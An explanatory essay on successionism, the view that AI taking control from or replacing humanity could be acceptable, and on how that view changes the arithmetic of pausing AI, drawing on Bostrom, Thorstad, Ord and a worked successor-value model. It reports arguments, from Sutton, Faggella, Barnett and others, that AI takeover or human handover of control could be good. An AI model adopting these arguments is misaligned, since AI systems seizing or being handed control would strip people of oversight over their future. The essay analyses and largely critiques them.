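# Successionist premises in arguments over pausing or accelerating AI

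## What successionism is and what a pause is weighed against

Successionism is the view that it could be acceptable, or even good, for AI to take control of the world from humanity or replace it altogether. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, coined the term. Few people would call themselves successionists, but the view matters to the wider debate over whether to slow AI down. Anyone who weighs a pause in AI development against its downsides has to put some value on the futures it might prevent, including one in which AI runs the world. Someone who thinks that world would be worthless has far more reason to fear rushing AI development than someone who thinks it would be about as good as a human one.

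A pause can be any deliberate delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, whether it lasts six weeks or fifty years. Acceleration means developing advanced AI sooner, or opposing measures that would delay it. An AI successor is an AI system, or a civilisation of them, that replaces humans in directing the future, possibly with human consent. In an AI takeover, AI gains lasting control of the world without human consent, whether or not anyone dies.

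### Control and experience

Control successionism is the belief that human judgement should no longer steer the future. Its mildest form is a proposal about government. Human institutions have to rely on fallible officials, and an AI that people could prove incorruptible might make quite different arrangements possible. The strong form holds that humans should stop deciding the large questions, and perhaps even the course of their own lives, and that AI systems should decide these things independently.

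Experiential successionism concerns whose experience makes the world matter. Its adherents think a universe of AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could still have moral worth and might be better than any human future.

A person can accept either belief without the other. Someone might want a wise AI to govern eight billion contented humans while thinking that machines feel nothing. Someone else might think that digital minds could have very good lives and still want humans to stay in charge. The difference matters in practice when weighing a pause, because losing control to AI while everyone survives is a different loss from human extinction.

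Writers define successionism differently. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) uses "successionism" only for people who would accept human extinction, and "handoverism" for the hope that humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. On the broader definition, handoverism is a kind of control successionism. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) objects that the term excuses the many technologists who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species, as long as these are existing people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. That is a fair complaint about the politics of the word, but people who hope to upload their minds expect to live through the transition, so they have a lot to lose if an indifferent AI takes over first. Someone who would be content with any sufficiently impressive machine does not have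 that reason for caution.

### Who holds it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote an early book on the idea, *Mind Children* (1988). In it, he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to displace humans.

The best-known episode is a 2015 argument between the Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Musk of "speciesism" because Page thought that digital minds should be free to take over and Musk did not. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Page would defend in print. Musk's own position has since become harder to read. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and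 then hands over to the main system.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and some of the alarm it caused. Teslo takes the post to mean that Musk has accepted replacement, but one sentence on social media is little evidence of that, and Musk has also backed technology to amplify the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, has set out his reasons at more length. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

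1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that control will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. All of this is a forecast, and he gave separate reasons for welcoming it. He argued that understanding intelligence would complete a project that people have pursued for thousands of years. It would also move the universe from an age of replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed things that can design others. He thought we could choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

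Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that kinship would not reassure anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis. He would want to know what kind of change was coming before welcoming it. Sutton agreed that succession could turn out well or badly, and said he would want it to be voluntary. He also said he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more willing to take a chance on something else.

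Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should welcome it. Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to put it off. Sutton drew that inference in the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, which called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. Even if the four steps are right, they leave open when succession happens and what the successors are like, and a pause could affect both. Only the first step bears directly on pausing, since a world without a common authority may be unable to agree to pause. Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, has suggested in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that "inevitable", "desirable" and "heroic" are all ways of making an upsetting prospect easier to bear.

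Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the most active organiser of the four. At his "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025, which Vox attended, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any of ours. This is a form of experiential successionism that requires the successor to be worthy, and Faggella does not infer from it that developers should hurry.

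All four men talk mainly about machines that outgrow us. In the autumn of 2026, a larger group argued about control alone. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to think humanity should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. By early December Amodei had rejected handover outright, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI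 handoverism. I don't believe him*, still considered handover a reasonable inference from his writing.

The remarks about life-critical cases do not show much either way, because a patient who lets a machine choose the dose has delegated a task and can take it back. The essayist Scott Alexander is a clearer example of control successionism. Teslo quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity", provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals were the ones they intended. That condition could take a long time to meet.

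### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who oppose a pause usually rely on at least one of these:

- AI takeover is unlikely.
- AI takeover would not be bad.
- Delay is costly.

Only the claim that takeover would not be bad is successionist. A person can hold any one of the three claims and deny the other two, but the claims often appear in the same paragraph, which can lead readers to think they support each other.

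Suppose three people at a hospital are discussing a two-year pause, and each accepts exactly one of the claims. The anaesthetist trusts engineers to keep AI under control, thinks losing control would be a calamity, and sees no great harm in waiting two years. The radiologist expects AI to take over whatever anyone does, thinks the minds that follow us will be at least as worthwhile as we are, and doesn't much care whether they arrive in 2030 or 2130. A patient with a degenerative disease thinks takeover is both likely and dreadful, but knows that a treatment delayed by two years will come too late.

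Real cases are less tidy, but there too people can accept one claim without another. Teslo opens her essay with an employee of a large AI lab who expects humanity to end up permanently under the rule of an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. He makes much the same forecast as Sutton but feels quite differently about it, and told her that this was "not my preferred outcome", only better than everybody dying.

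Each claim also needs its own kind of support. The likelihood of takeover depends on engineering and on how AI systems behave. Whether takeover would be bad is largely an ethical question, but it also depends on whether AIs have experiences, which is a hard factual question. How much we would lose by delaying is a question for medicine and economics. A good argument that AI will cure cancer, for instance, does not support the claim that an AI civilisation would be a good successor to humanity.

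### What goes into the comparison

One side of the comparison is the risk that a pause would remove. Its size depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the pause, how far the pause would lower that chance, and how bad the catastrophe would be. People tend to argue about how likely the catastrophe is and skip how much a pause would help, which depends on what anyone would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in pausing in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, though he didn't estimate by how much.

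Successionism affects how bad someone thinks a catastrophe would be. Successor value, written *s*, is the worth of an AI-run future as a fraction of the worth of a human-directed one. If *s* is 1, the two are equally good; if it is 0, the AI-run future is worth nothing; and if it is negative, that future is worse than nothing. The higher someone sets *s*, the less long-run value they think a takeover would destroy and a pause could save.

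The case against a pause includes the benefits it would postpone. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the timing matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Most such benefits would still arrive after a pause, but people would die or suffer in the meantime. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a much larger loss, the value that goes unrealised while the universe stays unsettled, though he drew a cautious conclusion from it. A pause that binds only some developers may also change who builds powerful AI first. That could increase the risk instead of reducing it, so it could count for or against a pause.

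The result also depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, every life that might exist matters, including lives whose existence depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are chiefly those who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose a pause lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation. On a person-affecting view, this is roughly the whole gain, to be weighed against the people who die waiting for treatments. On an impersonal view, the gain also includes one per cent of all the lives that would have come afterwards, which could be vastly larger.

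The choice between an impersonal and a person-affecting view matters just as much for AI successors. On an impersonal view, their lives count if they can fare well or badly at all, and enough good ones might make up for the loss of ours. On a person-affecting view, minds that do not yet exist carry little weight, and a machine civilisation, however good, does not compensate the people it killed. The argument that successors would make up for the loss of humanity therefore needs something like the impersonal view. The case for speed on behalf of today's patients is strongest on the person-affecting view, so it is hard to make both arguments at full strength.

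The standard term "existential risk" leaves open whether AI could count as humanity's successor. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. This definition doesn't mention humans, and an AI civilisation that began on Earth would be Earth-originating intelligent life. If AI killed everyone and went on to achieve something wonderful, that would arguably not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though it would be if the AI achieved nothing of value. Two people may therefore give different odds of existential catastrophe from AI only because they disagree about the value of what AI would do, even though they agree about what it will do.

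### The proposals of 2026

By late 2026 the companies that build AI were facing these questions in practice. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. It did not call for using those tools yet. Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months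 apart. At the end of the same month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it outstrips people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, thought this was a fancy way of having no limits.

Altman and Brockman argue from human control of the future, which a convinced control successionist would not accept as a reason. Amodei's position is less obvious. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company's delay is a pause on any broad definition. He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Someone who thought an AI-run world would be worthless could give the same three reasons.

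## Astronomical waste and why it was first an argument for caution

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development* (2003), published in the journal *Utilitas*, estimates how many potential lives go unlived for each year the universe remains unsettled. Stars are already burning, and almost all of their energy goes unused. If that energy could one day support worthwhile lives, then each year of delay means fewer of those lives.

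### The cost of a second

Bostrom considered only the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain carries out about 10¹⁷. One star could therefore support 10²⁵ human minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so he put the loss at roughly 10²⁹ lives per second of delay.

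This counts as a loss only if a computer that does what a brain does would also have the brain's experiences. Bostrom therefore repeated the calculation for biological humans. He assumed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, and the loss was still over 10¹³ lives per second of delay.

Both figures assume that the lives would be worth living. For a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, bringing settlement forward by one second would then do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom presented this conclusion as tempting but argued that it was wrong.

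### Why risk outweighs delay

Delaying space settlement takes some years off a future that could last for billions, while a catastrophe before settlement takes away all of it. Bostrom wrote that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

We can derive that figure by assuming that a settled supercluster would support about the same number of lives each year until a fixed date a billion years from now. Each year of delay then reduces the total by a billionth. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, which is as much as ten million years of delay would remove. The break-even delay is actually somewhat longer, because delay loses less if we might never have got there anyway. If the chance of success is 80 per cent to begin with, it is about 12 million years.

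The number of lives appears on both sides of this calculation and cancels out, so the answer is the same for 10²⁹ lives per second as for 10¹³, even if Bostrom's figure for the brain is wrong by a factor of a million. The answer depends on how long the delay is compared with the future. A two-year pause would lose two billionths of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by just two ten-millionths of a percentage point.

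Pablo and Leo, who edited the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, estimate that delay would waste even less. The universe is about ten billion years old, so they expect its resources to shrink by no more than about one part in ten billion each year. On that estimate, a decade's delay would waste a billionth of what we could achieve. A 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

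Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about making technology safe than about developing it quickly, though he acknowledged that a person-affecting view gives more reason to hurry. By the same reasoning, a pause would be a mistake if it raised existential risk even slightly, for example by letting a more careless developer take the lead. His argument therefore does not show that any particular pause is safe.

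### What the paper counts as failure

The argument depends on which outcomes count as losing the future. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses the definition of existential risk from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which leaves room for AI to count as humanity's successor. But in the sentence after the definition, *Existential Risks* says that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled", as if losing humanity and losing intelligent life were the same thing. They would be the same if an asteroid wiped us out, because nothing would take our place, but not necessarily if AI replaced us.

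Readers noticed this early. In an online thread about Bostrom's 2011 draft *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*, one commenter pointed out that unfriendly AIs are also Earth-originating intelligent life. The thread also included doubts about whether "life" was the right word for them. By 2013 Bostrom's definition referred to destroying the potential for "desirable future development". That wording makes a worthless AI civilisation a failure but leaves open whether a flourishing one without humans would be a success.

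"Astronomical Waste" (2003) does not specify whether the future minds it counts must be descended from humans. It refers to human lives throughout, which suggests that Bostrom had our descendants in mind. But the larger of his two estimates consists entirely of minds running on computers. Anyone who relies on that estimate has accepted that nearly all the value in the future could exist without human bodies. They could still deny that an AI with neither human ancestry nor human-like experience would count, but they would need a reason.

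Suppose a pause would make AI takeover less likely and have no other effect except to delay space settlement. If takeover would leave the future without value, the paper's arithmetic supports waiting for a very long time. If the AIs would fill the supercluster with lives as good as ours, preventing takeover has no long-run benefit, and each second of the pause still means up to 10²⁹ fewer lives. The paper then becomes an argument for speed, and Matthew Barnett, an advocate of acceleration, has since used it as one. Most people would value an AI civilisation somewhere between these extremes, and the length of pause the arithmetic supports depends on where.

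### How the phrase changed its meaning

"Astronomical waste" originally meant the value lost by delaying settlement of the universe. Other writers soon used it for the value lost if the universe is never settled at all. Pablo and Leo give several examples, including the researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 reference to the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid suddenly wiped out humanity. In 2019 Siebe Rozendal wrote that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". Pablo and Leo suggest calling this larger loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "waste" for the loss from delay.

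The argument also broadened. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously. But he thought many kinds of action might affect it, and that Bostrom's reasoning gave no special support to reducing existential risk. In a paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Beckstead set out the "standard version" of the argument, which concludes that shaping the long-term future is overwhelmingly important.

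Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* applies similar thinking to decisions that could become permanent once advanced AI exists, such as what rights digital beings have and who gets the resources of space. It suggests, among other things, deliberately postponing or accelerating such decisions so that people make them differently. On this view, a pause might be worthwhile even with no danger of takeover, if people used the time to choose better.

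The change of meaning causes little trouble when the threat is an asteroid. But an AI that took over might put the stars to use sooner than humans could have, which would mean less waste in Bostrom's original sense. Someone who calls human extinction by AI an astronomical waste therefore assumes that whatever the AI did with the stars would be worth much less than what humans would have done, which may be true but needs an argument.

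### Whether the future will last long enough

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on a future lasting around a billion years. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that such a long future is hard to reconcile with the belief that we live in very dangerous times. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at about 20 per cent this century. If the risk stays that high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last long, whatever we do about present dangers.

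Thorstad's simplest model, which he took from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, so when the risk is 20 per cent, lowering it by one percentage point adds five years' worth of value. A fixed reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world because humanity is likely to go extinct soon afterwards anyway.

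Thorstad does not work out what this means for delay, but the calculation is simple. A risk of 20 per cent per century is about 0.22 per cent per year, so each year of waiting reduces the expected value of whatever comes after it by about 0.22 per cent. Raising the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 81 per cent increases that expected value by 1.25 per cent, which offsets between five and six years of delay. A two-year pause would therefore have to lower the risk by a little over a third of a percentage point to make up for the delay. That is far more than Bostrom's arithmetic requires, but if Amodei is right that a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, a pause could still easily achieve it.

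Thorstad also considered a future that improves over time. If humanity spread through space in every direction, the value of each century might grow with the cube of time. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century, and removing a tenth of a 0.2 per cent risk would be worth about 75 million times as much as the present century. Growth therefore adds much more to the value of reducing risk if the risk is low.

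The most promising reply, as Thorstad himself says, is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the high risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Bostrom's figure is fully restored if the danger ends with this century and the risk then falls to about one in ten million per century, since humanity could then expect to last about a billion years.

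Thorstad found too little reason to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thought they said too little about how this would happen. He found Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more promising. In that model, richer societies eventually spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. But it treats consumption as the source of danger, while the dangers that most worry people come from new technology, and it assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety. Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from those at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all sources.

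In a footnote, Thorstad also set aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is probably the most important reply for arguments about succession. Such an entity would be an AI successor unless people kept the power to overrule it. Someone who counts on it to secure a billion-year future can't also treat every transfer of control to AI as the loss of that future, so they would have to say which AIs they would accept.

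Thorstad (2023) argued in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. He also questioned whether people would fill the available space. According to one projection he cites, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will be born, even with no risk of extinction.

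That projection is a serious problem for Bostrom's estimate of over 10¹³ biological lives per second. It affects the digital estimate much less, because computers can copy minds without anyone wanting children. Thorstad left digital minds aside partly because their population might follow a quite different pattern. If he is right about birth rates, nearly everyone who could ever fill the supercluster would be digital, and the astronomical figures would matter only to people who think digital minds count morally.

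### Whether speed gains anything

Thorstad's challenge mainly weakens the case for caution. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, Ord found a gap in the case for speed. He imagined a burst of progress that left everything, from science to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. If life keeps getting better, this looks like a lasting gain, because every later year is as good as the year after it would otherwise have been.

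Ord showed that the gain from advancing progress by a year depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, much higher one. But if progress itself brings the end, perhaps through a weapon invented at a certain stage, the end also comes a year sooner. People then reach the better years earlier but get no more of them, and they lose a year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

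Bostrom's argument that delay loses value assumes that a civilisation would end at a fixed date, no matter when it started. Stars burn down at the same rate whether or not anyone uses them, so a civilisation that would have lasted until they went out loses something by starting late. But a civilisation that would collapse after a million years of its own history, with most of the stars still burning, loses almost nothing, because it would have the same million years slightly later.

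Some readers objected that Ord does not discount the future, which was one commenter's first reaction on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*. Ord had anticipated this objection. If we care less about later people, speeding up progress can look good even when it shortens the future, but he thought few advocates of progress would want to defend it by appealing to impatience. He was more open to the idea that progress could lengthen our future by protecting us from natural disasters. But the natural risk is small, and progress seems to be adding larger risks.

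Ord's result concerns moving everything forward together, and he did not conclude that progress is bad. The result does not directly settle whether to pause AI, because a pause would hold back one technology while medicine and politics carried on. Ord calls changes of this kind "differential progress" and suggests that it might make sense to speed up moral or institutional progress while delaying some technology. Opponents of a pause can still argue that AI is the wrong thing to delay, but they can't show this just by pointing out that progress has been good for us so far.

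In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the future by adding up the value of humanity over time. He said in the comments on a forum post, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, that this was not meant to cover all the value in the universe. If AI wiped out humanity and then built a flourishing civilisation, Ord's measure would include nothing after the last humans died, while a successionist would also count the value of the AI civilisation.

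## How the value placed on AI successors changes the sums

Including the value of an AI civilisation in the sums requires at least a rough number for it. The small model below shows how much the case for a pause depends on that number. It is only an illustration and does not come from a published source, although several published models also have to choose such a number in some way.

### A small model

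Suppose a future that humans direct is worth 1, a lifeless one is worth 0, and one that AI runs is worth *s*, the successor value. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover if nobody pauses. On the impersonal view, the future is worth 1 with probability 1 − *p* and *s* with probability *p*, so its expected value is 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). If *p* is 10 per cent and *s* is 0.25, the expected value is 0.925.

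A pause lowers the chance of takeover by *d*. Wherever it prevents a takeover, the world gets a future worth 1 instead of one worth *s*, so the benefit is *d*(1 − *s*). The pause also delays everything by *D* years. If the future would have lasted *T* years, with the same value in each year and a fixed end date, the delay loses a fraction *D*/*T* of whatever the future was going to be worth. The pause is therefore worthwhile if:

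*d*(1 − *s*) > (*D*/*T*) × (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))

This leaves out a product of two small numbers. Including it would shorten the delays below by less than 3 per cent. The table assumes that *T* is a billion years, *p* is 10 per cent, and the pause lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point.

| Successor value (*s*) | Benefit of the pause, as a share of a human-directed future | Cost of each year's delay, in billionths of the same | Longest pause worth having |
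|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.8 | 25 million years |
| 0 | 1% | 0.9 | 11 million years |
| 0.25 | 0.75% | 0.925 | 8.1 million years |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1 million years |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2 | −1% | 1.1 | None |

If each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay when *s* is 0, which is Bostrom's original figure. It is worth 7.5 million years when *s* is 0.25 and 1 million when *s* is 0.9.

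The bottom two rows represent successionist views. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* tentatively describes the value of alignment work as very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian, which is close to the row where *s* is 1. If *s* is 2, a takeover would be an improvement, so a pause that made it less likely would do harm even if it caused no delay.

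The top row is for someone who fears that AI would fill space with suffering. If they also thought takeover more likely than not, they would expect the future to be worse than nothing. They would then see each year of delay as a gain, even if it did nothing for safety.

Real proposals are for pauses of years, not millions of years. A ten-year pause gives up about a hundred-millionth of the future, so if it lowers the risk by one percentage point, the loss outweighs the gain only when *s* is above about 0.999999. Nobody can judge the worth of a civilisation that precisely. In this version of the model, then, almost anyone who thinks AI successors would be worth less than us by any margin they could estimate should support the pause, and anyone who thinks they would be worth as much or more should oppose it.

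Saying that AI successors would be "about as good as us" is therefore surprisingly unhelpful for deciding how long to delay. Someone who means 99 per cent as good should accept a delay of 100,000 years to lower the risk by one percentage point, while someone who means exactly as good should accept no delay for that purpose.

### The benefit vanishes while the cost hardly moves

The value placed on AI successors, *s*, affects the benefit of preventing a takeover much more than it affects the loss from delay. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 eliminates the benefit, but it only raises the loss from (*D*/*T*)(1 − *p*) to *D*/*T*, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − *p*). The loss grows by 11 per cent if the probability of takeover, *p*, is 10 per cent, and doubles if *p* is 50 per cent.

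Valuing AI successors increases the loss from delay only slightly, because that loss was already large when only human-directed futures counted. It adds the lives that AI would have supported in the 10 per cent of cases where it took over, and the loss in the other 90 per cent of cases stays the same.

The vast number of AI lives that would go unlived during a pause adds little to the argument against one. Someone who thinks an AI-run future would be worthless can accept nearly all of that loss and still favour waiting for millions of years. The argument depends on the claim that nothing would be lost in a takeover, and a large number of potential lives is no evidence for that.

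Counting digital minds also makes no difference if humans would create them too, because the number of lives still cancels out, as it did in Bostrom's arithmetic. The one exception is if humans stayed biological for ever while AIs filled the same stars with digital minds whose lives were just as good as ours. Then *s* would be about 10¹⁶, the ratio of Bostrom's digital estimate to his biological one, and a takeover would be better than anything humans could achieve. But this would require our descendants to control a whole supercluster for a billion years without ever creating or becoming digital minds. If they did either even occasionally, *s* would be much lower.

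### Shorter horizons and other dangers

The case for waiting in the first table depends almost entirely on the assumption that the future lasts a billion years. The next table keeps the ten-year pause, the one-point reduction and the 10 per cent chance of takeover, and changes only how long the future lasts.

| Length of the future (*T*) | The pause fails if *s* is above about |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.999999 |
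| 1 million years | 0.999 |
| 100,000 years | 0.99 |
| 10,000 years | 0.9 |
| 1,000 years | 0.09 |
| 900 years | 0 |

If humanity can expect to last another ten thousand years, about twice the length of recorded history, someone who thinks AI successors would be slightly worse than us could have good reason to oppose the pause. Below about 900 years, a pause that lowers the risk by one point or less isn't justified even for someone who thinks an AI-run future would be worthless. Thorstad's more dangerous worlds, in which humanity can expect only a few more centuries, fall in this range.

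Discounting has much the same effect as a short future. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred of today's years. Economists often discount like this, so a pause can look far more harmful in their models than in Bostrom's arithmetic, even when they agree with him about the risk. The small model also overstates the loss in such cases because it gives no value to the years of the pause, when billions of people would be living their lives. That omission matters a lot over a hundred years but hardly at all over a billion.

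Ord's point about end dates, by contrast, favours longer pauses. If civilisation ends at a certain stage of its development, delay pushes the end back too, and *D*/*T* nearly disappears. In his essay for Forethought, Ord also suggested studying end dates that are partly fixed and partly tied to progress. If half the delay were made up at the end, the loss from a pause would halve, and the longest worthwhile pause would double.

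The bigger problem for the billion-year figures is that something else might destroy civilisation while it waits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a simple 2021 model of this by Binder, which weighs the background risk that builds up before superintelligence arrives against the one-off risk of launching it. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of background risk would lower it.

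Binder's condition is easy to extend to successors. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining takeover risk each year. If an AI-run future is worthless (*s* = 0), it makes sense to wait until the takeover risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. For other values of *s*, the acceptable risk is 1 per cent divided by 1 − *s*, which is 2 per cent when *s* is 0.5 and 10 per cent when *s* is 0.9. Here the answer changes gradually with *s*, and ordinary disagreements about it, such as 0.5 against 0.9, change the length of the wait by years.

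Ord's estimates suggest that the background risk could be nearly this high. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that he attributes about ten percentage points of his one-in-six risk to AI. That leaves six to seven points from everything else over roughly a century. At that rate, a ten-year pause exposes humanity to about two-thirds of a percentage point of other risk. If the pause lowers takeover risk by one point, it fails once *s* exceeds about 0.4, compared with 0.999999 in the original model.

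This correction is severe, but the extra ten years of danger count in full only on the generous assumption that advanced AI would end the other dangers as soon as it arrived. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would stay just as threatening afterwards, the pause doesn't increase the total danger from them. The calculation also assumes that every other existential catastrophe would leave a lifeless world, though some would not.

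### What published models put in the same place

Many models fix the value of an AI-run future in advance, usually at zero. The economists Growiec and Prettner compare a world where AI never takes over with several in which it does. In their starkest disaster scenario, the AI maximises the same kind of utility function as a benevolent planner would, but applies it to some good of its own, such as paperclips or an endless novel written by a language model. Human utility drops to zero at death, and the AI's own good does not count towards social welfare, so *s* is 0 by construction.

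On that basis, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who could not remove the risk of extinction would often prefer not to build such an AI at all. The result can reverse if extra consumption adds to welfare without limit, because the gains from a successful AI can then outweigh the chance of losing everything. Giving the AI's goods some value would also weaken the result. A value of zero seems right for paperclips, but it would be harder to defend if the AI's good were the happiness of a trillion digital minds. The equations do not distinguish between these cases.

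Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) takes a similar step with a simpler formula, in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how well we flourish if we do. Surviving here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as "roughly zero-value" futures, so both count as failures to survive.

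Assigning zero value to an AI-run future is safer in that formula than in a comparison with humans. In Forethought's worked example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but would achieve only a tenth of the best feasible value if it does. Raising that tenth to an eighth would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. If an AI-run future would achieve a twentieth of the best feasible value, it would be close to zero on the formula's scale but worth half as much as the human future, so *s* would be 0.5. Someone who expects less from a human future would give the same AI-run future a higher *s*.

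Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, leave open how much AI activity is worth. Their total welfare is the utility of human consumption plus λ, an "identity parameter", times the utility of unverified AI activity, added up over time with a discount. λ is 0 on what they call the parasite view, where the AI activity is pure waste, and 1 on the successor view, where it is the consumption of our descendants. If λ is 1, human consumption could fall to nothing without lowering total welfare, provided that the AI activity yielded enough utility to make up for the loss.

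This is the closest published counterpart to successor value, but λ and *s* measure different things. λ is a weight on whatever utility AIs have, while *s* is the worth of the whole future they would create. Someone who set λ at 1 could still put *s* near 0 if they expected AIs to experience very little, or above 1 if they expected AIs to experience a great deal. The activity Catalini and colleagues have in mind is also work that passes automated tests but doesn't do what people wanted, such as software with a hidden security flaw. Even a committed successionist would find it hard to say whose welfare that would be.

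*Balancing safety and waste*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the question more usefully. Its spreadsheet has separate entries for how moral a superintelligence's goals and future human goals are likely to be. If each side got what it wanted, *s* would be roughly the first entry divided by the second. The author guessed that the future will be better than today whether or not the AI safety movement succeeds, but is much more likely to be good if people deliberately shape the AI's values. That seems to put *s* between 0 and 1.

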